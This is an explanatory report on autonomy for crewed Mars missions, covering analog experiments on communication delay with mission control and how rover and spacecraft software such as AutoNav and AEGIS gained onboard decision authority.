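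Spare parts are a harder problem, because the crew can't use a replacement that is still on Earth. According to Valinia and colleagues, a crew's ability to handle faults would change during the voyage. Astronauts would get to know their ship better, but they would use up spare parts and medicines and forget some of their training, which short lessons during the flight could refresh. They would largely lose the option of turning back soon after departure.

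Vera and colleagues argue that a Mars mission needs simultaneous progress on equipment reliability, artificial intelligence, training and delayed help from Earth, because each covers only part of the problem. More reliable equipment, for example, prevents only the failures engineers have thought of.

### Letting an astronaut write the schedule

Between December 2016 and July 2017, an astronaut on the space station became the first to plan a working day in space and then carry it out. The astronaut dragged tasks from a list onto a timeline in Playbook, a scheduling program on a tablet. If a task broke a rule, for example by needing a radio link that was unavailable at that time, Playbook outlined the task in red.

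The test had five sessions, and in the last two the astronaut planned the whole day. The first of these plans still broke a rule, but the second did not. Marquez and colleagues trace the problem to the way Playbook marked forbidden times. Suppose a task can run only at 10:00 and another task already fills that slot. Playbook would mark the whole day as forbidden, although moving the other task to noon would free the slot. Plans for the station contain hundreds of such rules.

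The astronaut could use the program after an hour of training on the ground, months before the flight, and some practice in orbit. Without being asked, the astronaut also adjusted the timeline to show when tasks had actually started, which gave controllers a record of the day. Teams on the ground needed more help than the astronaut did. They wanted to know in advance when to have the right specialist on duty, so the astronaut had to finish each plan two days early. For a crew at Mars, planners would have to tie fewer tasks to a particular specialist's working hours.

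Newer scheduling aids may help. Karasinski and Shelat found that people who used them finished 20 percent faster and broke 33 percent fewer rules, but the differences were not statistically significant.

### Diagnostic and medical assistants

Since 2025, several groups have tried language models, programs that answer questions in ordinary language, as advisers for crews or spacecraft. NASA and Google are developing a medical assistant for crews that have no doctor or cannot reach one. It accepts text, speech and pictures, and The Jerusalem Post reported that early tests showed promise of reliable diagnoses. Revolgy's *Google AI becomes NASA’s first doctor for deep space missions*, a technology company's blog post, reports 88 percent accuracy on simulated ankle injuries. An ankle injury can usually wait for advice from Earth, so this result is little evidence of how well the assistant would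 handle emergencies. The assistant ran on Google's cloud computers, so a Mars ship would have to carry its own copy.

The crew of China's Tiangong space station used a language model, Wukong AI, to support a spacewalk after a cargo ship delivered it in July 2025, according to China Daily (2025). BOOM's *China Deploys AI Chatbot Wukong to Support Space Missions* describes one part of the system on the station for immediate problems and another on the ground for deeper analysis. A Mars crew and mission control might divide their work similarly. But one spacewalk doesn't show how often the assistant is right, and a crew in Earth orbit, unlike one at Mars, can check its answers with controllers at once.

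Other tests concern equipment failures. *Empowering All-in-Loop Health Management of Spacecraft Power System in the Mega-Constellation Era* (2026) describes an assistant for satellite power systems. It correctly recognized the system's operating condition in all 50 tasks, taking less than three seconds each time. With only 50 tasks, the true error rate could still be as high as about 6 percent. Recognizing a familiar condition is also easier than explaining a fault nobody has seen before.

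*A Computational Framework for Cross-Domain Mission Design and Onboard Cognitive Decision Support* (2026) tests language models on ten simulated failures, each with the signal delay, the time available and a list of possible responses. The model has to choose a response and state whether the situation justifies acting without input from Earth. The list makes the answers easy to score, but a crew facing something like the 2013 cooling failure would first have to work out what its options were.

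Few studies have tested remedies for communication delay. Karasinski (2025) reviewed 52 studies and found 15 that measured effects of delay relevant to spaceflight, only four of which tested a remedy.

### How far authority should move

Controllers know each system in more depth than a crew of four could, and a hasty decision on board can do harm. In 2013, restarting the pump made the cooling loop colder, and it took many specialists to work out what to try next. Vera and colleagues therefore expect people on Earth to work on any problem that develops slowly enough for them to exchange messages with the crew.

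Astronauts know what is happening now, while controllers study readings that may be out of date. In earlier tests that Vera and colleagues cite, crews with communication delays of five minutes or more performed about as well as crews with no contact.

The two arguments conflict mainly over faults that do harm within an hour or two, because one answer from Earth might arrive in time but a second would not. Much then depends on whether the crew can undo its first step, as it can after switching off equipment but not after venting coolant into space. A workable rule would let the crew take reversible steps at once but require it to ask Earth before irreversible ones whenever time allows.

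Rader and colleagues warn that the crew's and controllers' understanding and actions "can and will diverge rapidly" when a situation changes quickly. In the pump example, controllers recommended a step the crew had taken 15 minutes earlier. After a few such messages, astronauts might read advice less carefully and miss a warning they need. They might also gradually replace Earth's priorities with their own. Controllers could lose confidence in the crew too, but Grace notes in *Investigating the Impact of Communication Delay on Mission Control* that research has largely neglected how delay affects mission control.

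Controllers could make their advice more useful by attaching conditions to it. The instruction "Start the spare pump unless it has leaked" would still have been correct at minute 55. The crew could report what it plans to do next as well as what it has done, so that controllers can base their advice on the ship's likely condition when the message arrives.

Some decisions would pass to the crew even if mission control kept formal authority over them. In the station's scheduling test, the astronaut's changes took precedence over conflicting changes from the ground, but mission control could override them. At Mars, even if mission control responded immediately, its override could arrive 40 minutes after the astronaut changed the plan, when the task might already be finished.

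## What do experiments show about crews working with delayed communication?

Researchers imitate a crew's distance from Earth by delaying every message for a set time. They have done this on the space station, in an undersea habitat and in sealed rooms on land. NASA calls such rehearsals analog missions. In all these settings, people found working with mission control slower or more frustrating when messages were delayed. The size of the harm is less certain, because most experiments involved few people and many combined the delay with other stresses.

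| Experiment | Setting | People | One-way delay | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space station study | Earth orbit | 3 astronauts, 18 ground staff | 50 s | similar work without delay |
| NEEMO 16 | undersea habitat off Florida | one crew | 5 and 10 min | no delay |
| NEEMO 18–20 | the same habitat | 12, in three crews | 5 and 10 min | the two delays with each other |
| HERA | sealed habitat in Houston | eight crews | up to several minutes | no delay, in some tests |
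| Mars-500 | sealed modules in Moscow | 6 | 8 s to 12 min | no other crew |
| SIRIUS-19 | the same modules | 6 | 5 min | first and last ten days without delay |
| Controller study | 21-day analog mission | mission controllers | 20 min | no delay |

### Fifty seconds on the space station

*Communication Delays Impact Behavior and Performance Aboard the International Space Station* (Kintz and Palinkas, 2016) describes an experiment in which astronauts and ground staff did ten ordinary jobs, six with no delay and four with a delay of 50 seconds each way, about a quarter of the shortest delay from Mars. NASA's mission operations managers suggested 50 seconds because they thought it would not endanger the station.

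The researchers also varied how important and how familiar each job was. While communication was delayed, the crew did the weekly cleaning (familiar and not important), loaded waste into a cargo ship (familiar but important), replaced broken research equipment (unfamiliar but less important) and maintained a spacesuit (unfamiliar and important).

The crew finished all ten jobs without serious trouble, but the astronauts reported lower well-being and poorer communication during the delayed jobs, according to a NASA review by Karasinski, Landon and colleagues (2025), *Assessment of the State of Communication Delay Research in Preparation for Missions*. The delay was also associated with stress and frustration. Kintz and Palinkas also mention performance problems, though participants rated their own performance.

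The experiment can't show whether delay matters more for important or unfamiliar work, because it included only one job of each kind with delayed communication. If the spacesuit maintenance went badly, the cause might have been its importance, its novelty or something specific to spacesuits. According to an earlier plan in Palinkas, Chou and colleagues' *Assessing the Impact of Communication Delay on Behavioral Health and Performance*, the researchers had hoped for 16 jobs, half of them with delayed communication.

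The astronauts thought some of the jobs needed too little conversation to be a good test. One wanted the delay to last a whole day, to see what happens as a crew falls further behind schedule. A delay of 50 seconds each way would add almost 17 minutes to a job with ten questions, so six such jobs would put the crew 100 minutes behind.

### Choosing samples across a ten-minute delay

A crew loses less time if planners know in advance which questions will need an answer from Earth. NASA tested this in 2014 and 2015 on three missions to Aquarius, a habitat 19 meters underwater off Key Largo. The 12 participants made 17 simulated spacewalks totaling 56 hours (Chappell, Graff and colleagues, *NEEMO 18-20*, 2016).

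On each walk, two divers went to sites that scientists had chosen from pictures. They marked possible samples, filmed them with helmet cameras and went on to other work. Meanwhile, scientists on shore studied the video and sent their choices to a crewmate in the habitat, who guided the divers when they returned to take the samples. If no answer had arrived by then, the divers followed the original plan.

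If messages take 10 minutes each way and the scientists take 5 minutes to decide, the divers need 25 minutes of other work while they wait. But on NEEMO 20, the scientists took at least 10 minutes. They spent much of that time searching the video for a usable picture and marking it up, so better software might help more than faster decisions.

In NEEMO 20, the scientists preferred a looser rule that let them answer at any time before the divers needed their decision. This worked well because the divers were usually behind schedule, which gave the scientists more time. Had the divers been ahead of schedule, the scientists would have had to decide faster, perhaps before seeing all the pictures. Extra time can also put the divers further behind, because scientists who study the pictures for longer may request more samples.

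The crews of NEEMO 18 and 19 rated the method totally acceptable with both delays. On those missions, though, the scientists' answers were written beforehand, so only NEEMO 20 tested real decisions. The science team was also small and avoided the arguments that a larger one would have. None of the three missions included walks without a delay, so the results show that the method is workable but not how much science was lost because of the delay.

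Participants preferred text and marked-up pictures to voice for messages between the habitat and shore. This preference doesn't prove that text worked better, and the crews rated the method equally acceptable whether they could use only voice or only text. Better evidence comes from a 2014 laboratory experiment by Fischer and Mosier, which Karasinski and colleagues summarize. In that experiment, teams took longer to repair failures when communication was delayed, mainly when they spoke instead of writing. Teams without a delay may have been more likely to make incorrect repairs.

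In BASALT, a NASA project that rehearsed Mars walks on volcanic ground, Stevens and colleagues found that the science team worked more frantically with a 5-minute communication delay than with a 10-minute one. The scientists hurried at 5 minutes because they thought they could still influence the walk, but at 10 minutes they accepted that they had less influence and worked more calmly.

### Emergencies under water

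An earlier Aquarius crew, on NEEMO 16, found a 5-minute delay much harder to work with. The crew and controllers handled three urgent, unfamiliar tasks with no delay, a 5-minute delay or a 10-minute delay. Palinkas and colleagues report that the crew felt a 5-minute delay was the same as having no contact. "Whether it was 5 minutes or 20 minutes, we were on our own," one participant said.

One task simulated a crew member being stung by a lionfish, a venomous reef fish. The 5-minute communication delay between the crew and the doctor put the patient's safety at risk. Controllers also reacted to what they had last seen the crew do, although the crew had since moved on, as in the pump example in the previous section.

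Delay affected these missions differently because some decisions are more urgent than others. A crew can wait half an hour to choose a rock, but a patient with a serious sting may need help before the first answer arrives from Earth. NEEMO 16 cannot show how quickly the danger grows as the delay gets longer, because it had only one crew and three tasks.

NEEMO 15 was meant to measure the effect of delay by increasing it in steps from 30 seconds to 20 minutes, but bad weather ended the mission after two of the 12 planned tasks. Only one of the two had a delay, of 30 seconds. Because one task was a medical emergency and the other a fire, comparing them shows little about the effect of delay. Leveton, Keeton and colleagues (2012) report in *Examination of Communication Delays on Team Performance* that operational changes also led organizers of a desert rehearsal to abandon its planned 50-second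 delay.

### Why HERA crews left tasks unfinished

HERA is a NASA habitat where crews spend up to 45 days on a simulated space mission. Howell (2019) reports in *Astronauts Struggle with Finishing Tasks on Mock Space Missions* that eight crews there completed only 20 to 60 percent of certain team tasks that required problem-solving and creative thinking.

Delay may have contributed, but these figures cannot show by how much, because the crews were also short of sleep and lived with noise and vibration. Without results from rested people doing the same tasks with no delay, nobody can tell whether 60 percent was a bad score or the tasks were hard.

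To test delay more directly, Tanaka and colleagues had teams in another HERA experiment pass messages through a network of people. Karasinski and colleagues report that four out of five messages reached their destination when there was no delay, but only one out of five did when the delay was three minutes.

Delay can cause many failures when a task consists mostly of passing messages, but how many depends on how researchers design the task. If a message must go through four people in turn and each step takes an extra three minutes, it arrives 12 minutes late. With a 10-minute time limit, every such message would fail, while with a one-hour limit, all might arrive in time.

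### Months in isolation

Longer simulations can show how relations between a crew and the ground change over time. In Mars-500, six men spent 520 days in sealed modules in Moscow, starting in June 2010. The communication delay varied as it would on a flight to Mars and back, and each man answered a weekly questionnaire about conflicts.

The six men reported conflicts with mission control five times as often as conflicts with each other, according to Basner, Dinges and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological and Behavioral Changes during Confinement in a 520-Day Simulated Interplanetary Mission*. But two of the men accounted for 85 percent of the conflicts and reported the most stress and exhaustion, and one of those two developed lasting insomnia. Two others showed no disturbed behavior and reported no distress. A crew with different members might have produced quite different numbers.

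The conflicts with controllers may have had causes other than the delay. Controllers direct the crew's work, and arguing with them may feel safer than arguing with a crewmate one has to live with for the next year. No second crew lived under the same conditions with instant communication, so the effect of the delay can't be separated from these other causes.

*External Communication of Autonomous Crews Under Simulation of Interplanetary Missions* (Supolkina, Yusupova and colleagues, 2021) describes how delay could make such conflicts worse. During Mars-500, the crew told controllers less about its problems and made more decisions alone. Controllers then knew less about the situation and gave less useful advice. Each side came to rely on assumptions about the other, and both grew more dissatisfied.

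The researchers call this growing distance "detachment", and they saw it again in SIRIUS-19. Three women and three men spent 120 days in the same modules, with a 5-minute delay for most of that time. In the first ten days, when the crew could talk to controllers by phone without a delay, they had 320 conversations lasting 11 hours in total. In the last ten days, when the phone was available again, they had 34 conversations lasting 77 minutes in total.

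The delay was no longer in effect in those last days, so it could not have prevented phone calls. The crew may have got used to managing without the ground, or may have had fewer questions once it knew the routine. It also sent fewer video messages, down from about 200 in the first week to fewer than 120 a week near the end, and mentioned problems and requests in them less often. Contact rose temporarily around the simulated landing, which suggests that the crew still turned to controllers when it had something new to do.

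In a 105-day rehearsal for Mars-500, crew members gave higher ratings to their mood and their freedom to plan their work when they had more autonomy. Karasinski and colleagues warn that the communication delay changed along with the crew's autonomy, so the effects of the two are hard to separate.

The same problem affects HI-SEAS, a habitat in Hawaii whose crews work with a 20-minute delay and almost complete autonomy. HI-SEAS's *Mission Operational Autonomy* describes a study designed to follow a crew and its support team over eight months as they move from low to high autonomy. NASA's CHAPEA missions, in which four people live for more than a year in a simulated Mars habitat in Houston, also combine delay with isolation and limited supplies. If the crew's mood or cohesion changed during such a mission, researchers could not tell from that change alone which of these had caused it.

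### Controllers make mistakes too

*Mars Mission Communication Delays and Impact on Mission Controller Performance* (Diamond, Leon and de León, 2025) examined controllers who worked with a 20-minute delay for part of a 21-day analog mission. The controllers completed every real-time task but left 16.7 percent of the delayed tasks unfinished. The unfinished share was 12.5 percent for routine tasks and 33.3 percent for tasks involving a problem. The controllers also made errors on six task forms with the delay, compared with one in real time.

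These percentages may be based on very few failures. The smallest whole numbers that fit all three are 24 routine tasks with three unfinished, and six problem tasks with two unfinished. If those were the actual counts, the true overall failure rate could be anywhere from about 6 to 35 percent. That range assumes the tasks were independent, but the same controller may have done several.

The results also depend on task design. With a 20-minute delay each way, a task with three exchanges takes two hours even if everyone replies immediately, so whether it counts as unfinished depends on how much time the researchers allow. The delay also came in one continuous block, so practice or fatigue may have affected the comparison.

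The controllers' workload ratings put the delay in perspective:

| | Real time | 20-minute delay |
|---|---|---|
| Routine tasks | 34.0 | 38.6 |
| Tasks involving a problem | 52.8 | 58.7 |

The delay raised the ratings by about 5 or 6 points, while a problem raised them by about 19 or 20. Controllers also reported more stress when they faced a problem, but the delay did not significantly change their stress. The crew could not detect these changes in stress, so astronauts on a real mission might not know when controllers were struggling.

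### More authority for the crew

In 2012, NASA used a mock deep-space habitat in Houston to test a combination of software and communication methods designed for delay. Crews and controllers first worked as they would on the space station, then with the new software and methods. Frank and colleagues found that workload and difficulty in coordinating rose with the delay, and that the changes reduced both. With the changes in place, a longer delay reduced the crew's workload, perhaps because astronauts were interrupted less, but the controllers' workload still rose.

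NASA tested the remedies together, so the results don't show which one helped most. They do suggest that giving a crew more independence can create extra work for ground controllers, who must figure out what the crew has already done.

On NEEMO 14, NASA tested autonomy more directly by letting a crew set its own objectives and plans for some tasks. Cohesion and performance were better during these tasks than when mission control made the decisions. However, the crew had little autonomy on days 4 and 6 and more on days 10 and 11. By then the crew members knew each other and the habitat better, which could explain some or all of the improvement.

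Software can help a crew use its authority. Chappell, Abercromby and colleagues found in *Analog Testing of Operations Concepts for Mitigation of Communication Latency* (2016) that crews could use planning tools to change an existing plan if its goals and limits were clear. This matches experience with scheduling on the space station, where hidden rules caused problems.

### Keeping track of the conversation

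Delay can make a correct answer misleading. Suppose that messages take 5 minutes each way and a crew asks at 10:00 whether to close a valve. Controllers read the question at 10:05 and reply "Yes, go ahead" at 10:06. At 10:08, before the reply arrives, the crew asks whether to open a second valve. When the reply arrives at 10:11, the crew may take it as the answer to the second question and open that valve, although controllers have not yet received the question.

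A message protocol prevents misunderstandings by setting rules for how people write or speak. Each message might state its subject, when it was sent and which earlier message it answers. For example, "Answer to your 10:00 question: yes, close the first valve" is hard to misunderstand whenever it arrives.

Mosier and Fischer tested such protocols on NEEMO and HERA missions. Trained crew members rated their contact with mission control about as effective on days with a delay as on days without one, while untrained crew members rated it much lower on delayed days. These ratings measure how well crew members thought they had communicated, which may differ from how well they did the work. Controllers commented that crew members had performed tasks improperly and needed time-consuming help. The controllers also found it harder to assert themselves over a delay.

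A method called Space Braiding organizes several conversations at once, so people can continue one while they wait for an answer in another. ESA's *Enabling effective communication for human space exploration beyond Low Earth Orbit* reports that a therapist on the ground used it to give a crew member psychological therapy with a 5-minute delay. Therapy is a demanding kind of conversation, but it leaves time to reflect, which an emergency does not.

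### Delays and tasks that remain untested

Researchers know least about the shortest delays beyond Earth orbit and about problem-solving at the longest ones. *The Impact of Delayed Communication on NASA's Human-Systems Operations* (Parisi, McTigue and colleagues, 2024) reviews 32 experimental results from 22 papers. Six results involved planning or making a surface walk and five involved science on a walk, but only four involved equipment failures and one involved emergency response.

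Of the 32 results, 28 used one-way delays between 30 seconds and 22 minutes. Parisi and colleagues found only one result with a delay in the range expected for new Moon missions. It came from a study of air traffic controllers, who found a 5-second voice delay less acceptable than a 1-second delay, but directing aircraft is quite different from guiding an astronaut through a repair.

Delays of a few seconds may also be awkward. ESA suggests that short delays lead people to interrupt each other and send messages that cross, because they keep talking as they normally would. When the delay is several minutes, nobody expects a normal conversation. The effect probably depends on the task. In an ultrasound experiment that Karasinski and colleagues cite, an expert could still guide beginners to useful images with a one-way delay of 2.5 seconds. *Communication Delays in Cislunar Space* describes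 a NASA laboratory study of delays of 4 to 12 seconds, and NASA also planned lunar delays for later HERA missions.

Four papers examined problem-solving with a Mars-like delay, and all used 5 minutes each way, though the maximum is 22. If controllers need 15 minutes to prepare each answer, a crew with a two-hour emergency can get four successive answers at a 5-minute delay but only two at 22 minutes. A method that works at the tested delay may therefore fail at the maximum.

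None of the 15 studies that Karasinski and colleagues examined most closely measured contact with families either. In interviews, people from analog missions said that they missed hearing their families' voices when the delay forced them to rely on email, and that they treasured recordings.

### What recurs, and what rehearsals leave out

Communication delays made coordination slower or harder in laboratories, in habitats on land and under water, and among mission controllers. Finding this in several settings is better evidence than any single experiment, because the settings had different weaknesses. Delays do the most harm when a task needs quick exchanges, and less when people can prepare choices and do other work while they wait.

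Crews with a delay also tend to rely less on the ground. HERA crew members told interviewers they ignored messages that were out of date or irrelevant to their current task. Some enjoyed the freedom from micromanagement and grew closer to each other, while others felt severely lonely. Delay therefore affects mood and cohesion less consistently than it affects coordination.

Nobody in these experiments had to depend on delayed advice to survive. *Houston, Do You Copy?*, by Cranford and Turner, reports that mission control sits just outside the HERA habitat. The men in Mars-500 could leave at any time, and one participant in an earlier Russian simulation left halfway through. Aquarius is more dangerous because divers cannot swim straight to the surface after days under pressure, but doctors and rescuers can still answer them immediately.

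Managers were reluctant to delay messages during risky work on the space station because the dangers there are real. Researchers cannot withhold help from someone with a real injury to study the effects of a delay. *Cognitive Neuroscience in Space* lists radiation and the impossibility of rescue among the conditions that simulations cannot reproduce.

Fear could change the results. A frightened crew might follow old instructions too closely, or it might stop listening to controllers who cannot see what is happening. A crew that ignores an important message in HERA spoils a test result, but a crew that does so at Mars could lose its air supply.

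## Is it necessity or demonstrated trust that expands onboard authority?

The rovers Spirit and Opportunity, which landed on Mars in 2004, drove themselves for about 5 percent of their distance. By October 2026, Perseverance had driven itself for about 90 percent of its distance, according to Universe Today (2026). Signals take as long to reach Mars as they did in 2004, so the delay can't explain why people now leave much more of the driving to the rover.

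People may have come to trust onboard software by watching it work. But they have also relied on software that had never been used in space, such as the program that chose Perseverance's landing point, because instructions from Earth could not have arrived in time.

### Two claims that can be tested

The necessity claim is that people give a spacecraft authority wherever controllers on Earth cannot respond in time, regardless of the software's record. Amini and colleagues come close to this when they argue that a spacecraft needs autonomous functions wherever events happen too fast for commands from Earth to arrive in time. Ono and colleagues apply similar reasoning to whole programs, estimating that exploring the outer solar system one step at a time, as NASA explored Mars, would take centuries.

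The trust claim is that onboard authority grows with a good record, even where controllers on Earth could handle the decisions. *LLMSat* (2024), a paper on spacecraft controlled by language models, describes the space industry as risk-averse and calls for a "step function increase in trust". It says better software won't be enough, because operators need to work with a system long before launch to learn how it responds. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* proposes rating trust separately from technical readiness, which implies that capable software can still be untrusted.

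Many writers on the subject credit both necessity and demonstrated trust. Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020), in *Assured Autonomy*, call onboard autonomy "often the sole solution" for ambitious missions and say it must also win people's trust. Amini and colleagues write that confidence from early missions allowed later ones to fly more ambitious functions.

The necessity and trust claims make different predictions in two situations. If Earth can't decide in time and the software has no record, the necessity claim predicts that people will hand over the decision, while the trust claim predicts that they will refuse. If Earth could decide in time and the software has a good record, the necessity claim predicts that people will refuse, while the trust claim predicts that they will hand over the decision.

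In the table, software has a flight record if something similar had already done the same job in space. Controllers on Earth count as able to decide in time when waiting for their answer would only delay the mission.

| | No flight record | Flight record |
|---|---|---|
| Earth too slow | Authority given: Perseverance's landing point, DART's steering, OSIRIS-REx's touchdown. Planned: Dragonfly's flights. Unbuilt: the Europa lander | Authority given: Deep Impact's steering |
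| Earth able to decide in time | Authority given: Perseverance's On Board Planner, Zhurong's driving. Planned, then paused: Gateway's vehicle manager | Authority given: Perseverance's driving, AEGIS on Curiosity. Rarely given: functions like those of Remote Agent |

Mission teams let new software make decisions when controllers on Earth could not respond in time, which supports the necessity claim. One example is NASA's OSIRIS-REx, which collected a sample from the asteroid Bennu in October 2020. Ono and colleagues recount that Bennu was much rockier than expected, so the team judged the planned lidar navigation too risky for the touchdown and replaced it with an experimental method that used pictures. A signal took about 18 minutes each way, so the software had to decide by itself whether to continue or back away. DART is a less clear example, because Deep Impact had already steered itself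 into a comet with different software.

When controllers on Earth could manage without onboard decisions and the software had a track record, the evidence is mixed on whether demonstrated trust expands onboard authority. Perseverance's driving and AEGIS, software that picks rocks for a rover's instruments to study, support the claim. Remote Agent, which planned activities and diagnosed simulated faults on NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft in 1999, is evidence against it. Amini and colleagues say that such demonstrations don't lead to routine use, and that NASA's largest missions and those it selects by competition don't regularly use functions that have already worked in flight.

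Saving time and staff explains better than necessity or demonstrated trust why people gave authority to new software when controllers on Earth could have kept making the decisions. Perseverance's team had managed for more than two and a half years without the On Board Planner. Planners had run on Deep Space 1 and in Earth orbit, but none had scheduled a rover's day on Mars. Zhurong, China's first Mars rover, drove itself for more than 40 percent of its first kilometer or so, although it could have stopped and waited for instructions.

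### How rovers came to drive themselves

A self-driving rover photographs the ground with two cameras side by side and calculates the distance to thousands of points. It uses these distances to map the terrain, picks a path around rocks and steep slopes, drives a short way and repeats the process. NASA calls its version of this software AutoNav. Most of the figures in the table come from *Perseverance Rapid Traverse Campaign* (Rankin, Del Sesto and colleagues, 2023).

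| | Spirit and Opportunity | Curiosity | Perseverance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landing | 2004 | 2012 | 2021 |
| Processor | 20 MHz | 133 MHz | two at 133 MHz and an image-processing chip |
| Pixels processed per step | 10,000–50,000 | 40,000–200,000 | 240,000–1,200,000 |
| Pause at each step | about 2 min | about 2 min | usually none |
| Share of distance self-driven | about 5% | about 6% | about 90% |

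The pauses made self-driving slow. At the rovers' top speed of 4.2 cm per second, driving 1 meter takes 24 seconds. A two-minute stop after every meter would raise that to 144 seconds, six times as long. Rankin and colleagues report that the older rovers drove as much as 4 to 10 times more slowly when they steered themselves. The rovers' teams mostly used AutoNav to add some tens of meters at the end of a drive, past the ground people could see in the pictures.

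The share of distance that rovers drove autonomously barely changed between Opportunity and Curiosity, though it should have risen steadily after 2004 if a good record were enough. Verma, Maimone and colleagues (2023) report in *Autonomous robotics is driving Perseverance rover's progress on Mars* that Opportunity drove itself 2.4 km in 14 years, and Curiosity only 1.1 km by April 2022. Wheel damage and the scientists' priorities also limited Curiosity's self-driving, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of trust.

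The share of driving that rovers planned themselves jumped when they no longer had to pause to process images. In March and April 2022, little more than a year after landing, Perseverance drove 5 km in 31 sols and planned 94.8 percent of that distance itself. Its dedicated chip processes images so quickly that the wheel motors, rather than the computer, limit its speed.

The algorithm also changed. Robotics Center's *Perseverance Smashes Autonomous Driving Record on Mars* (2026) explains that the software ranks about 1,700 possible paths and runs its slow, detailed collision check on only the best few. The check also allows for slipping by treating each wheel as larger than it is, according to a paper quoted in IFLScience's *NASA Releases Video of Perseverance Rover's Record-Breaking Drive on Mars*. These changes let the rover cross ground with many more rocks.

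The software's record had more influence on where the team let it drive. For the 2022 campaign, planners chose to send Perseverance 4.8 km around sand ripples and rocky outcrops rather than 2.4 km through them, partly because AutoNav had already worked well on ground similar to the longer route. They expected the rover to cover 200 to 250 meters a sol on the long route, but less than 50 on many sols of the short one.

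The team was also cautious about slopes. At first, AutoNav could not enter ground tilted more than 16 degrees, a figure based on how badly a test rover had performed in pure sand. That limit was enough for nearly all of the crater floor, but in spring 2024 steeper and rockier terrain stopped all self-driving for two months. Engineers then revised the software and its settings, and Verma (2026) reports that the team raised the limit to 24 degrees after thousands of simulations.

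The 90 percent figure overstates how much steering the software does. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) breaks down the distance driven up to December 2025 by mode, and Perseverance covered only 75 percent of it in the mode that lets the software steer around obstacles. The higher figure apparently includes stretches where the software examined the ground while the rover followed a path sent from Earth. Even 75 percent is about 15 times the share for Spirit and Opportunity.

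People also set the general route, place waypoints up to about 120 meters apart and mark areas to avoid. AutoNav detects only the shape of the ground, so it can't recognize soft sand that looks flat.

### Checking its position against a map

A rover's estimate of its own position gets worse as it drives, which makes it harder to avoid areas its team has marked off limits. On one drive in 2022, Perseverance had to pass between two craters that were off limits. After 470 meters, the rover stopped because its position was too uncertain for the software to guarantee a safe path between them. People had to compare the rover's pictures with orbital maps before it could continue.

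Perseverance can now make this comparison itself. At the end of a drive, it takes five pairs of pictures and matches them with an orbital map, much as its landing software did, but at a resolution of 50 cm. It first ran the full process on Mars on February 2, 2026, after a 159-meter drive.

The rover calculates its position on a commercial processor that it originally carried to communicate with the Ingenuity helicopter. The processor is more than 20 times as fast as the main computers but has no protection against radiation, and engineers found at least 46 faulty cells in its memory. They wrote software that avoids these cells and runs each calculation at least twice. The rover accepts a position only if two answers agree to within about 10 cm. In the February test, the first run failed because of a memory error, but the next two gave identical answers.

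Engineers relied on a check that would catch most of the processor's errors when they granted this new authority. They knew the processor's memory was failing, so its record doesn't explain their decision. Necessity doesn't explain it either, because people could still find the rover's position whenever it stopped.

### AEGIS and its gradual adoption

Curiosity's scientists choose rocks for its laser from pictures of its surroundings, but after a drive they have no pictures of the new surroundings until the next planning day. In the meantime, the rover used to fire at a fixed angle and hit soil about half the time, according to JPL's *Laser-targeting A.I. Yields More Mars Science* (2017).

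AEGIS uses this time better. It finds sharp edges in a picture, joins them into closed outlines and treats each outline as a possible rock. It then discards unsuitable rocks, such as those beyond the laser's 7-meter range, and ranks the rest by how well they match the size, shape and brightness the scientists asked for. Francis, Estlin and colleagues report in *AEGIS Intelligent Targeting Deployed for the Curiosity Rover's ChemCam Instrument* that this takes four to eight minutes on the rover's computer.

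The success rates in the first section, 93 percent with AEGIS and 24 percent without, come from 2.5 km of driving over new ground (*AEGIS autonomous targeting for ChemCam on Mars Science Laboratory*, 2017). They show how often the laser hit the material the scientists most wanted, but not whether the software would select an important rock of a kind nobody had listed.

AEGIS gained its authority in stages. Francis and Estlin (2018), in *Automating Science on Mars*, write that Opportunity received AEGIS in 2009 to aim a camera. Engineers installed it on Curiosity in October 2015, after testing it on the rover's twin on Earth. Over the next few months, they had it process pictures and select targets, then gradually let it act on its choices, until it could point the instrument and fire the laser. Scientists began using it routinely in May 2016 and ran it 54 times in the first eleven months.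 At the time, NASA planned to make it available on Perseverance from the start of surface operations.

Another instrument has since gained similar authority. *Adaptive sampling with PIXL on the Mars Perseverance rover* (2024) describes an X-ray instrument whose software adapts its measurements to the chemistry it has just found. Its developers believe this is the first time a spacecraft on another planet has made a decision based on a material's composition.

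AEGIS is the best evidence for the trust claim, because each success led to wider use. It was also easy to trust, because a poor choice wastes only a few minutes and built-in checks prevent AEGIS from firing at the rover or pointing the telescope at the Sun. Software whose first mistake could destroy the spacecraft might not gain authority so quickly, even with a good record.

### When planners avoid the decision

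When people on Earth can't respond in time, planners can change the mission instead of letting software decide. Mars rovers stop driving during solar conjunction, and Dragonfly will normally land only at places people have had time to study. Planners can also drop a mission. The Europa lander, which would need to make many decisions on board, remains unbuilt, though cost and competing priorities make it hard to say how much that need contributed.

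Authority that planners grant out of necessity is usually narrow. Amini and colleagues write that engineers could model and supervise the decisions of Deep Impact's navigation software well enough to trust it. OSIRIS-REx could either touch the asteroid or back away. Perseverance's landing software had only seconds to choose a landing point, and it chose from places within reach on a map that people had already checked for hazards.

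Perseverance's driving software has more freedom, although people on Earth could do much of its work. Over three sols in April 2022, the rover drove 699.9 meters while its team planned each new stretch without knowing where the last one had ended. The need for immediate decisions may explain why software gets any authority, but its track record seems to matter more for how long people let it run unsupervised.

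### Ground tests in place of a record

A flight record is often too short to justify much trust. With 95 percent confidence, the number of successes in a row needed to rule out a given failure rate is roughly

successes needed = 3 / failure rate

Ruling out a failure rate above 1 percent for a landing system would take about 300 landings without a failure. Even 20 successes in a row would be consistent with a failure rate of almost 14 percent. A landing system will never fly hundreds of times, so most of the evidence has to come from tests on Earth.

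Perseverance's landing complicates the test of the two claims. The mission needed the software to decide on board because control from Earth was too slow. The software had no flight record, but the mission team let it fly because it had passed its tests.

Ground tests can matter even when software has a good flight record. Perseverance received new driving software in August 2025, but engineers could not finish testing the new functions in time because they had taken some wheel motors from the rover's twin on Earth to test how long the motors would last. Maimone and colleagues report that the team switched off the untested functions, although the rover had driven itself successfully for more than four years.

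The tests' reliability depends on how closely they match real conditions. Thousands of simulated drives can show how AutoNav handles slopes of known sand, but if real sand is looser, they may all repeat the same error. The planners themselves misjudged the ground in 2024, when a hill that looked firm and easy to climb gave the wheels very little grip.

Mission teams also take less risk when they have more to lose. Curiosity's team installed 13 small software fixes in the rover's first ten years, about one every nine months. Perseverance has received one about every 30 months. Maimone and colleagues attribute this partly to greater caution, because Perseverance must keep working until it can deliver its samples to a future lander.

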